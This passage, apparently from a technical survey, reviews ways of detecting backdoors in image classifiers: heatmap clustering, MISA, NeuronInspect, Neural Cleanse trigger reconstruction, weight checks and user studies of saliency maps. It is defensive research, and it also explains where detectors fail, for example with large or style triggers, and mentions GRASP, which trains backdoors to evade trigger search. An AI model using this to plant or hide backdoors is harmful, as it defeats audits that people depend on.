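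The weaker heatmap results could reflect a weaker backdoor. At strength 32, the attack mostly failed, so the network may not have relied on the sticker enough for it to dominate the heatmaps. The attacker had also distorted these images to make the signs harder to recognise, and the activations could have encoded that distortion. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

The assumption that the defender knows the suspicious class also matters. Two-way clustering flags part of any class it receives, so running it on all 43 classes would produce many false alarms without an additional check, such as Chen and colleagues' comparison of cluster sizes. Even this check may not be reliable. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering* reports that activation clustering flagged no clean images in five runs on chest X-rays but flagged some in CIFAR-10 runs without any poison, for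 unexplained reasons.

The network was also very small. Heatmap clustering takes much longer than activation clustering because it uses the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, so Schulth and colleagues suggest using activations for a first check and heatmaps for a closer look. They also proposed repeating the experiment on larger networks such as ResNets, but no one seems to have published a replication.

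### Recent work with SpRAy

Most of the recent work concerns spurious features in medical images. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) applies SpRAy to brain scans, using the positive-only rule. It warps every heatmap to a standard brain before clustering, so it handles position differently from Schulth and colleagues. Heatmaps of traffic signs could be aligned in a similar way, since signs have standard shapes. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) also uses SpRAy to look for shortcuts in Alzheimer's classifiers.

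In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) start with a few suspicious images and search for others that share the same feature. They estimate a direction $v$ in the activations that represents the feature, as in P-ClArC, and rank all other images by $v^\top a$. A person checks the top of the list, corrects the labels and repeats the process with a better estimate of $v$. This could help when there are too few poisoned images to form their own cluster, if the auditor has already found some examples by other means. LRP can then start from this direction instead of a class score, which gives a heatmap of the feature itself. Pahde and colleagues used the approach on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and vision transformers, but experts still had to judge which features were spurious.

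Delzer and Bender (2026) reported less favourable results from an independent test in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They used SpRAy to sort training images by whether they contained a spurious feature, and deliberately chose hard conditions, with little data and very few images that broke the link between the feature and the class. SpRAy struggled with complex features and with groups of very unequal size. A careful attacker produces such unequal groups, so this result agrees with the failure at 2% poisoning.

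### Flagging unusual maps at run time

A defender without the training data can still compare a new image's map with the maps of known clean images. Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021), in *MISA*, built a defence on this idea that checks each image as the network classifies it. It uses DeepSHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT, instead of LRP, and works in three stages:

1. Compute a map for the class that the network predicted.
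2. Compare it with maps of clean images, using a one-class support vector machine, a model that learns the boundary of normal data.
3. If the map looks abnormal, cut out the features with unusually high values and insert them into 100 clean images. If at least half of those change to the predicted class, treat the image as triggered.

MISA starts with the pixels and repeats the procedure on the hidden layers until one of them flags the image. Kiourti and colleagues tested it on about 400 backdoored networks trained on digits, clothes, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. It detected about 97% of images with fixed triggers and wrongly flagged 15.5% of clean images. Detecting some triggers required the hidden layers.

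| Trigger | Found from the pixels alone | Found with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 patch | 93.6% | 99.4% |
| 8 × 8 patch | 74.3% | 94.0% |
| Patch in the centre of the image | 68.1% | 89.1% |
| Instagram filter | 0.3% | 94.0% |
| Smooth pattern over the whole image | 0% | 98.8% |

Pixel maps were practically useless for triggers that were filters or smooth patterns, but such triggers can still produce an unusual pattern of relevance among hidden features. LRP also gives relevance at every hidden layer, so it could replace DeepSHAP, although these results don't show how well it would work.

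Kiourti and colleagues also trained the support vector machine directly on the last layer's activations. On traffic signs, it flagged 76% of triggered images and every clean one. When trained on maps for the same layer, it flagged 99% of triggered images and 71% of clean ones. The maps were therefore more informative than the activations, but a 71% false-positive rate is far too high to be useful without the third stage.

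The third stage, the insertion test, accounts for most of the method's ability to detect triggers. Kiourti and colleagues skipped the support vector machine and ran the insertion test on every image for 23 traffic-sign networks. Detection rose slightly, from 97.8% to 99.4%, but false alarms rose from 12.7% to 19.1%. The maps mainly supply a candidate trigger, and running the network again shows whether it works.

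False alarms would still be a problem in practice. For fixed triggers on traffic signs, MISA wrongly flagged 18.7% of clean images. If one sign in 1,000 carried a trigger, there would be about 187 false alarms for each sign with a trigger.

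## When the user does not know what to look for

Clustering can group similar heatmaps for an auditor, but someone still has to decide whether the bright spot they share is a trigger. In most demonstrations of LRP and similar methods, the researchers planted the trigger themselves, so they know which image to use, which class score to explain and which location to check. An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular trigger or target class has to choose the images and the class, then judge every bright spot on every heatmap.

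This makes the task harder even if the maps are equally good in both cases. Suppose that one harmless map in 100 happens to have a bright, compact spot that looks like a trigger. Such a spot will rarely mislead someone who checks a single map for a suspected sticker. Someone who looks through 200 unrelated maps will come across at least one with a probability of

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87.$$

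Researchers who confirm a suspected artefact on a heatmap show that the map contains evidence of it, but not that a person would have noticed it unprompted or ignored the false leads.

### Confirming a known background

LRP is reasonably good at confirming a cue the user already suspects. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) trained a small network on birds in front of a sky and dogs in front of a bamboo forest. The network reached 97% accuracy on pictures of sky or bamboo without any animal, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. The paper then measured the structural similarity (SSIM) between each method's maps and a mask covering only the background. LRP scored 0.65 with the epsilon rule and 0.69 with a composite, while the gradient scored 0.62 and integrated gradients 0.70. Random maps scored almost zero.

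This was an easy test, since a background is much larger than a sticker and the researchers knew where to look. They also trained a network with 10% of the labels flipped. For all the methods, the map of a training image looked much the same whether its label had been right or wrong, with an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99. An auditor therefore can't count on a heatmap to reveal that a poisoned image has the wrong label, so the trigger itself has to stand out in the map.

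### Would you sell this classifier?

In the same work, 54 people played the role of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. For each model, participants saw photographs of dogs, each with the model's predicted breed and a heatmap. They rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

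One model was sound, and another had learned to recognise dog breeds by their backgrounds, because its training set showed every Chihuahua against a blue sky and every Great Pyrenees in snow. The other three conditions were a model with a randomised last layer, a model trained on random labels, and a sound model shown breeds that were not in its training data. The maps were computed using the gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. The table gives the average ratings for the first two models.

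| Maps shown | Sound model | Background model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Participants firmly rejected the models in the other three conditions, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They had less evidence against the background model, because its test photographs had the same backgrounds as its training set. Most participants said its maps didn't highlight the part of the image they expected, but their ratings varied widely and some still recommended the model.

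With integrated gradients, people rated the background model slightly higher than the sound one. LRP wasn't part of the user experiment, but Adebayo and colleagues group its epsilon rule with integrated gradients because both approximate gradient times input. The integrated gradients result is therefore the closest one for LRP, and it is discouraging.

The photographs themselves may also partly explain the better ratings for the other two methods. A set of Chihuahuas all standing in front of the sky looks odd even without a heatmap, and no comparison group saw only the photographs and labels.

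People who judge a model mostly by its labels on clean images would also approve a backdoored one.

### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied artefacts that the user doesn't know about. They used hand X-rays sorted by the child's stage of development, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They tied a single class to an artefact added to the images, which was either a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blurred background. The tag imitates a real problem. Delzer and Bender describe a pneumonia detector that relied on chest X-ray markers that differed between hospitals.

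To verify that a network relied on the artefact, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched. In the notation used earlier for the attack success rate, their spurious score is

$$\Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid f(x) \neq y_{\text{target}}\right].$$

A network counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every artefact and class. The spurious networks therefore responded to the artefact much as a backdoored network responds to its trigger. But all training images of the class carried the artefact, so the network had little need to learn what the class normally looks like, whereas a careful attacker would leave most of the class's images clean.

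LRP wasn't among the methods. The four kinds of heatmap were the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation. Two other methods don't produce heatmaps. TCAV measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept the user defines with example images. Influence functions rank training images by their effect on a given prediction.

For the heatmaps, all the measures are SSIM scores:

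- The known-signal measure compares the spurious network's map of an image that has the artefact with a mask covering only the artefact.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the maps that the spurious and normal networks produce for an image without the artefact. A high score means that nothing on the map would alert the user.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' maps of an image that has the artefact. A variant compares the normal network's map with the mask.

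The known-signal score for the tag was 0.47 to 0.79 with the three gradient-based methods and 0.76 to 0.88 with Guided Backpropagation. No method scored above 0.35 for the blur on any dataset. The maps barely reflected the blur, even though it affected a definite area, the background, and the researchers knew it was there.

The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. On images without the tag, Guided Backpropagation scored 0.64 to 0.75, so its maps looked similar for both networks. The other methods scored only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak similarity by the researchers' rule of thumb. But maps from two normal networks with different random starting weights might differ just as much, and without that comparison an auditor can't infer from a low score that anything is wrong. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the methods could reliably detect an unknown artefact.

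This measure corresponds to audit situation C, where the auditor has no triggered image. In situation A, the known-signal score shows whether the map would highlight the trigger, but only an experiment with people can show whether they would notice it.

### Bright tags in clean networks

The maps also highlighted artefacts that the network didn't use. Adebayo and colleagues gave images with the tag to normal networks and compared the resulting maps with the mask that covers only the tag. The similarity was above 0.4 for every method on every dataset. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of the normal networks matched the mask better than those of the networks that relied on the tag.

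| Similarity to the tag mask | Hands: relies on tag | Hands: normal | Knees: relies on tag | Knees: normal | Dogs: relies on tag | Dogs: normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

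The scores for normal networks probably overstate how brightly the tag showed. The mask is blank except for the tag, so a nearly blank map resembles it whether or not the map highlights the tag. The gap between the two kinds of network is more informative. It is often tiny, and is largest, at about 0.2, for integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation on the hand X-rays. An auditor sees only one network and would have to judge which kind it is from a single map.

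The tag's sharp edges and high contrast may partly explain this. LRP-0 has the same weakness. The rate of false alarms from LRP maps on clean networks is unknown.

### Why false alarms matter so much

Backdoors are presumably rare among the models that people audit, and this makes false alarms costly. Take some invented rates. Suppose that 2% of audited models have a backdoor, and that an auditor who reads heatmaps flags 80% of those and 20% of the clean ones. Of 1,000 models, 20 have a backdoor and the auditor flags 16 of them. The auditor also flags 196 of the 980 clean models. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

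$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.8}{0.02 \times 0.8 + 0.98 \times 0.2} = \frac{16}{212} \approx 0.075,$$

so about 1 flag in 13 is right.

Better detection hardly improves the share of flagged models that have a backdoor. If the auditor caught all 20 backdoors, that share would be 1 in 11. If detection stayed at 80% but false alarms fell from 20% to 5% of clean models, it would be 1 in 4.

Pasting the highlighted region onto clean images can also help. Suppose this second test confirms 90% of the real backdoors among the flagged models and wrongly confirms 5% of the clean ones. About 14 real backdoors and 10 false alarms would remain, so more than half of the remaining flags would be correct.

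The heatmaps still help in this example. Only 4 of the 788 models that the auditor doesn't flag have a backdoor, which is 0.5%, compared with 2% of all the models. But an attacker who knows that auditors read heatmaps could design a backdoor to avoid being flagged.

### Warned and unwarned users

For their own user study, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Participants again rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a model. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or influential training images, and a control group saw only the model's predictions. The table shows the median ratings.

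| Explanation | Normal model, unwarned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, unwarned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The only group that rejected the spurious model had both a warning and TCAV scores. TCAV works only if somebody has already thought of the artefact and supplied examples of it.

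Unwarned participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the spurious model a median rating of 3, against 4 in the control group, a statistically significant difference. The maps seem to have made people a little more doubtful, but a rating of 3 is still noncommittal and wouldn't keep a backdoored model out of use. More surprisingly, the warning made no difference to the median rating with SmoothGrad. Knowing that artefacts exist may not help much if the user doesn't know which one to look for.

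### A classifier that reads the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain more information than people can see. They replaced the human user with a second classifier that predicts whether an explanation came from a spurious or a clean network.

They used two sets of computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and three artefacts: a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each artefact, they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean networks with different starting weights. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each kind. Its accuracy on these unseen networks is the explainer divergence score, and guessing would give 50%.

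This design has the comparison that the cause-for-concern measure lacks. Clean networks also differ from one another, so the second classifier can succeed only by finding something that separates the two groups. In theory, its lowest possible loss, in bits, is

$$1 - D_{\text{JS}}(P_{\text{spurious}}, P_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions of explanations. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead, because their classifiers rarely came close enough to the theoretical optimum.

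The heatmaps came from integrated gradients, not LRP. The other explanations were influential training images and concepts extracted from the network's activations.

| Artefact | dSprites: heatmaps | dSprites: influential images | dSprites: concepts | 3dshapes: heatmaps | 3dshapes: influential images | 3dshapes: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
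| Stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

Influential images worked best on dSprites, and heatmaps worked best on 3dshapes. On 3dshapes, the second classifier was at least 98% accurate even when the image had no artefact and belonged to an unrelated class. A person could see nothing unusual in those heatmaps.

These results depend on information that an auditor usually lacks. To train the second classifier, somebody has to know the artefact and use it to build dozens of spurious networks for the same task, even though nobody tells the classifier where to look. Each artefact had its own classifier, so the scores don't show whether one trained on squares would detect a stripe. The near-perfect results could also reflect a general effect of training on altered images, which a harmless alteration might also produce.

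Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the SSIM measures. On artificial heatmaps, the known-signal score fell only from 1.00 for ideal maps to 0.965 for pure noise, while their own score fell from 82% to 51%. But in the 2022 study, two random images had an SSIM below 0.001. Any two maps get a high SSIM if their values are tiny compared with the constant in the formula, so the criticism may apply more to how Cardozo and colleagues scaled their maps than to the original results.

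### People reading LRP maps

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested LRP with 64 people who had a technical background. Participants predicted whether a VGG-16 network would recognise a cat or a horse in a new photograph. For each of 14 photographs, they could study 12 similar examples along with the network's successes and failures. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps of the examples.

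Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without maps and 50% for guessing. The difference between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.045), and the maps didn't make people more confident. In an audit, the network's errors matter most, but participants across all groups correctly predicted fewer than half of them because they expected the network to succeed more often than it did.

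The maps also changed what people paid attention to. When participants were asked what the network responded to, local features of the animal, such as its legs or outline, made up 84% of answers with maps, against 55% without. Participants with maps mentioned background and colour less often. This focus on local features could help people find a sticker, but it could lead them away from a trigger such as an image style or a colour filter.

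The choice of LRP rule may have worsened the results. Alqaraawi and colleagues used the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1, which loses much of the class information when applied to every layer. The experiment also had no planted artefact, so it measured general understanding of the network. In the user study of concept relevance propagation, participants looked for an artefact on LRP maps, but they knew it was a black border.

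Several newer user studies concern other methods. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps gave them enough information and made them trust the classification, which doesn't measure whether they could find a fault. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science students marked which of a model's concepts were spurious, so they already knew what kind of fault to look for. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions. A heatmap that misses the trigger could likewise leave an auditor worse off than no heatmap.

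### Medical audits with a named suspect

Recent audits in medical imaging avoid relying on visual inspection. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts related to a patient's sex, which a network can often recognise from cues that clinicians can't identify. Their method, OSCAR, compares the audited network with a reference network trained for the same task on balanced data and with a network that predicts the patient's sex.

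OSCAR divides the image into regions and ranks them by their importance to each network. Let $u$, $v$ and $w$ be the rankings for the audited network, the sex predictor and the reference. The method removes from $u$ and $v$ whatever a linear fit on $w$ can explain, and correlates the remainders:

$$\rho = \text{corr}\left(r_{u|w},\, r_{v|w}\right)$$

A high value means that the audited network and the sex predictor favour the same regions in a way the reference does not. In one test, Achara and colleagues trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs, using data in which almost all patients with that diagnosis were of one sex. The correlation was about 0.9 for a ResNet-50 and fell towards zero as they balanced the training data. They produced these maps mainly with Grad-CAM and used LRP as an additional check.

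Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, used LRP as the main method for ResNet-50 and AttnLRP for a vision transformer. They applied the comparison to single images and then grouped images with similar patterns, since a shortcut may appear in different places. Besides chest X-rays, they used tissue samples, where the shortcut was the hospital, and skin lesions, where it was the source of the images. On the X-rays, the evidence related to sex lay around the breast shadow and below the lungs, and the evidence for the diagnosis lay on the lungs. The groups also helped to predict errors, as the fifth of the images with the highest predicted risk contained well over a fifth of the errors.

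Covering the suspicious regions gave less convincing results. If a shortcut in those regions caused the unequal performance, covering them should have narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups. The gap narrowed on the chest X-rays but widened on the tissue samples and, for the ResNet, on the skin lesions. The maps can therefore identify regions that two networks have in common without showing that those regions cause the errors.

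In these audits, the auditor has to name the suspected attribute, label images by it and train two more networks, but doesn't need to know what the shortcut looks like. For the traffic signs, the attribute would be "has a yellow-green sticker". An auditor who already suspected the sticker could put it on a few clean signs and see how the classifier labels them.

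## Searching for a backdoor without a triggered image

Someone who has just downloaded a classifier usually has only the model and some clean images (audit situation C). Most detectors used here either search for a pattern that acts like a trigger or look for traces of a backdoor in the weights. At least one uses heatmaps instead.

### Comparing the heatmaps of different classes

Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019), in *NeuronInspect*, computed heatmaps for every output class from the same clean images and looked for a class whose maps differed from the rest. They expected the maps for a backdoor's target class to highlight one small, compact area that stays in the same place from image to image. Three numbers measure this for the maps $M_1, \dots, M_k$ of a class:

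$$f_{\text{sparse}} = \|M\|_1, \qquad f_{\text{smooth}} = \|\nabla^2 M\|_1, \qquad f_{\text{persistent}} = \|T(M_1) \oplus \dots \oplus T(M_k)\|_1$$

The first measure adds up the absolute values on a map. The second does the same after applying a filter that responds to abrupt changes, so a smooth map scores low. In the third, $T$ marks each pixel as bright or dark, and $\oplus$ is "exclusive or". With two maps, the third measure counts the pixels that are bright on only one of them. With more maps it is cruder, because a pixel that is bright on two maps out of four counts as full agreement.

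A weighted sum of the three gives each class a single value $f_c$. Its anomaly index is

$$\frac{|f_c - \text{median}(f)|}{\text{MAD}},$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the classes from their median. Huang and colleagues flagged a class if its value was unusually low and its index exceeded 2.

They tested four backdoored networks for handwritten digits and 20 for German traffic signs, with triggers from a single pixel up to 14 × 14 pixels. In every case, the method flagged only the target class. On the traffic signs, the index was between 3.04 and 4.03 for the backdoored networks and 1.34 for a clean one. The index still reached 2.24 for a translucent pattern over the whole image, a trigger that would be hard to locate with a heatmap of a triggered image.

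These results provide little evidence about false alarms, because the tables contain only one clean network per dataset. The clean digit network had an index of 1.77, not far below the threshold. The traffic-sign triggers also stayed in one corner, and a fixed trigger is more likely to produce a persistent bright spot than a sticker that moves around. In one test, the sparseness and smoothness measures each missed the target class when used alone, while persistence alone found it but also flagged two clean classes. The combination needed different weights for digits and traffic signs, and an auditor with a new dataset would have no known backdoor to tune them on.

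### Whether LRP could replace the gradient

NeuronInspect uses the gradient of the class score and sets negative values to zero during the backward pass, much like Guided Backpropagation. No one seems to have published a version with LRP. Replacing the gradient with LRP would probably not work, because LRP divides the score the image produced among its pixels, while the gradient measures how the score would change if a pixel changed.

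The two-input network from the section on conservation shows how the gradient and LRP-0 differ. With the object present and the trigger absent, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, so $h_1 = 4$, $h_2 = 0$ and the score of the target class is $-4$. The gradient for the trigger is 3, which correctly indicates that adding the trigger would raise the score. LRP-0 multiplies this gradient by the pixel value, which is 0, and so assigns the trigger zero relevance. NeuronInspect's clipping would also remove the trigger's signal, because that signal passes through $h_1$ with a negative sign. NeuronInspect's success on real networks suggests that some of their trigger detectors are already slightly active on clean images.

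The $z^B$ rule is more promising than LRP-0 because it can give relevance to dark pixels. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, the missing trigger receives $-1.7$ of the $-4$ points. The missing trigger counts as evidence against the target class and would appear as a negative spot on a heatmap.

An LRP version would also need a rule whose output depends on the class, which excludes the positive-only rule. That rule would make the sparseness measure redundant too, because apart from biases the measure equals the size of the class score, which the auditor can read from the network's output.

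Gradients on clean inputs have revealed backdoors in game-playing agents. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that computes an agent's gradients in ordinary game situations and passes them to a separate classifier. The detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a random backdoored agent higher than a random clean one, was 0.99 on one game and 0.98 on a modified version without further tuning. But the classifier had to learn from many agents already known to be clean or backdoored.

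### Reconstructing the trigger

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues looked for the smallest area they could change to make a classifier assign every image to a given class. If the class has a backdoor, changing an area the size of the trigger is enough. Otherwise, the area usually has to be much larger.

The method looks for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ with values between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

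$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

For each class $y_t$, it minimises

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \mathcal{L}(x', y_t, \theta) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

over a set of clean images $x$. The first term is low when the network assigns the altered images to $y_t$, and the second penalises large masks. Wang and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern worked on more than 99% of the images.

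They then compared the mask sizes of all classes using the anomaly index, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. Suppose seven classes need masks of 20, 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130 pixels. The median is 100 and the MAD is 20, so the smallest mask has an index of $80 / 29.7 = 2.7$ and the method flags its class. If the smallest mask had 50 pixels instead, its index would be 1.7 and the method would miss the backdoor.

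Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. All had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts all stayed below 2. However, the method also flagged 23 clean classes in a backdoored network that recognises 1,283 people. That is close to the 29 expected from the threshold, since 2.3% of values in a normal distribution lie more than two standard deviations below the mean.

The reconstructed triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images, but some looked quite different from the originals. The table gives the mask sizes, roughly in pixels.

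| Network | Original trigger | Reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 15 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 23 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171 |
| Faces, 2,622 people, square | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces, 2,622 people, watermark | 3,598 | 574 |

In the first four networks, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same place as the original trigger. In the last two, it appeared somewhere else and looked different. The attacker had designed those two triggers to excite particular neurons, and a much smaller pattern could also excite those neurons. The search also removes any part of a trigger that the network doesn't need.

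### Triggers that are hard to reconstruct

Large triggers are harder to detect because their masks are no longer unusually small. Wang and colleagues could not detect the backdoor in traffic signs once the trigger grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. Neural Cleanse did worse on Huang and colleagues' networks, where it found the target class for all 12 triggers of up to 10 × 10 pixels, for one of four at 12 × 12 and for none at 14 × 14. It also took about ten times as long as their heatmap method.

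The outlier rule relies on most classes being clean. When more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign classes were backdoored, small masks were too common to detect reliably as outliers, although the search still reconstructed the triggers. If several triggers lead to the same class, one run finds only one of them. Finding a trigger that works on only one class of image requires a separate search for each pair of source and target classes, or 1,806 searches for the traffic signs.

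Neural Cleanse also assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out that this excludes triggers that are image styles, and they search for the trigger among the network's internal features instead. Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, a way for an attacker to train the backdoor so that a gradient-guided search is likely to miss the trigger.

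The largest test of such methods was TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme in which several teams submitted detectors for evaluation on hidden sets of models. The best reconstruction method in each of five image-classification rounds had an AUC between 0.86 and 0.93. An AUC of 0.9 means that, given a random clean model and a random backdoored one, the detector rates the clean model as more suspicious one time in ten. Another team's reconstruction method scored 0.61 to 0.71 on three of these rounds, so performance depends a lot on the details of the search.

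Newer methods need less access or less data. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reconstructs a trigger for each class of an adapted image-and-text model from about 1,000 unlabelled images, which don't have to resemble the training data. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes DeBackdoor, which needs no access to the weights. DeBackdoor tries different shapes, patches and blended patterns on clean samples that amount to less than 1% of the training data.

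### Whether people recognise the trigger

A reconstruction that fools the network may still tell the auditor nothing about what to look for on a real sign. Besides their experiment on saliency maps, Casper and colleagues tested whether people could identify their twelve triggers from synthesised images. They compared nine methods:

- TABOR extends Neural Cleanse with further penalties on the size and shape of the pattern.
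- Four versions of feature visualisation generate an image that strongly activates either the target class's output or neurons inside the network.
- Adversarial patches are patterns optimised to fool the network wherever they appear in an image.
- Two methods use an image generator to make the patches, so that they look more like real objects.
- SNAFUE looks for patches of real photographs that affect the network in a similar way to the generated ones.

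Each method produced 100 images per trigger, and the researchers kept the ten that best achieved the method's objective. They showed these to 100 people per method, who had to choose the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

No method helped people find the right answer more than half the time. SNAFUE, the two generator methods and one of the visualisations of the target class's output did best. TABOR was among the worst, although it builds on a method that detects small patches well. The patches here covered 8% of the image, and TABOR's developers had already found larger and more complex triggers difficult.

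None of the methods worked for the style triggers. Showing people the images from all nine methods together gave the best overall result, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

An auditor would have a harder task than these participants. The researchers knew the target class and, for triggers that work on only one class of image, the source class too. With 1,000 classes, there are 999,000 possible pairs of source and target class. The auditor would also have no list of eight possible triggers. Even so, these methods had to work without any triggered images, whereas a heatmap of a known trigger requires one.

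### Traces in the weights

Other detectors use only the model's weights. In one of the simpler methods Reese and colleagues describe, the auditor adds up the last-layer weights for each class. A backdoored model has to assign images of every kind to the target class when the trigger is present, so that class tends to accumulate unusually large positive weights. The calculation takes almost no time, but it can't show what the trigger looks like.

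More elaborate weight-based methods learn from clean and backdoored models. They worked best on small models, while reconstruction remained more effective as models grew. In one TrojAI round on networks that locate objects in photographs, a weight-based method had an AUC of 0.75, while the best reconstruction method had 0.93.

Harmless differences in training can also look suspicious. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a test of weight changes at first flagged two of six clean models, both trained at an unusually low learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes removed these false alarms.

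Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, developed a check for vision transformers that needs no images and no collection of other models. The network obtains the score of class $i$ by comparing its final representation of the image with a vector $c_i$. If an early layer's output weights $W$ already point strongly towards one class, that may be a shortcut created by a backdoor. The method counts the strong matches in the first few layers,

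$$s_i = \sum_l \mathbb{I}\big[\,|c_i^\top W|_l > t\,\big],$$

and compares the highest count with the second highest:

$$Z = \frac{s_{\text{top}} - s_{\text{second}}}{\max(\text{std}(\text{all counts except the top}),\, t)}$$

A class is an outlier if $Z$ exceeds 3. The check takes about a minute per model.

The method easily detected WaNet, the warping attack, and BPP, which subtly changes an image's colours. An attack that generates an invisible pattern for each image was often a borderline case. It did not detect patch triggers. Karayalçin and colleagues explain that a transformer can recognise a slight distortion in each image patch separately, so the evidence reaches the classification token in earlier layers. A fixed patch trigger requires detectors that depend on its position.

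The check therefore detects some triggers that heatmaps reveal poorly, but misses the kind they reveal best. Its result also depends on the threshold and the number of layers, which an auditor would have to choose without knowing the attack. An attacker who controls the training could avoid leaving these traces.

### From a reconstructed trigger to a heatmap

The auditor can create the missing triggered images by pasting a reconstructed trigger onto clean images, which turns situation C into situation A. If the classifier reads a clean 50 sign as "80" once the pattern is added, LRP can divide the difference between the two scores among the pixels. The auditor also has the same sign without the pattern, so they can restore the original pixels in the region LRP highlights. If the answer returns to "50", that region was necessary for the error.

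The auditor can also run the opposite test, as Kiourti and colleagues do, by placing the highlighted region in other clean images and checking whether the classifier still predicts the target class.

Neither test proves that someone planted a backdoor. Neural Cleanse finds a working pattern for every class, clean or not, so LRP might highlight all 43 patterns on the traffic signs. The evidence for a backdoor is that one pattern is much smaller than the others. If that pattern also fools a clean network trained for the same task, it may only exploit a natural feature of the class. Reese and colleagues report that such natural triggers cause many false alarms.

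The reconstruction may also differ from the attacker's trigger. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) warns that some attacks hide the trigger among ordinary features of the image, and an imprecise search may recover those features instead. LRP would then explain the effect of the pasted reconstruction, and the auditor could look for the wrong pattern on real signs.

A reconstructed trigger can still help find images that contain the real one. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang and colleagues identified the neurons that the reconstructed trigger activates most and used them to screen new images. At a 5% false-positive rate, the screening missed fewer than 2% of triggered images in four networks, and 4.3% and 28.5% in the two whose reconstructed triggers looked least like the originals.

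If triggers are rare, most of the signs the filter flags will still be clean. LRP could help sort them by showing whether a bright region recurs in their heatmaps. The auditor could then cover any such region on the signs to see whether the network's classification changes.
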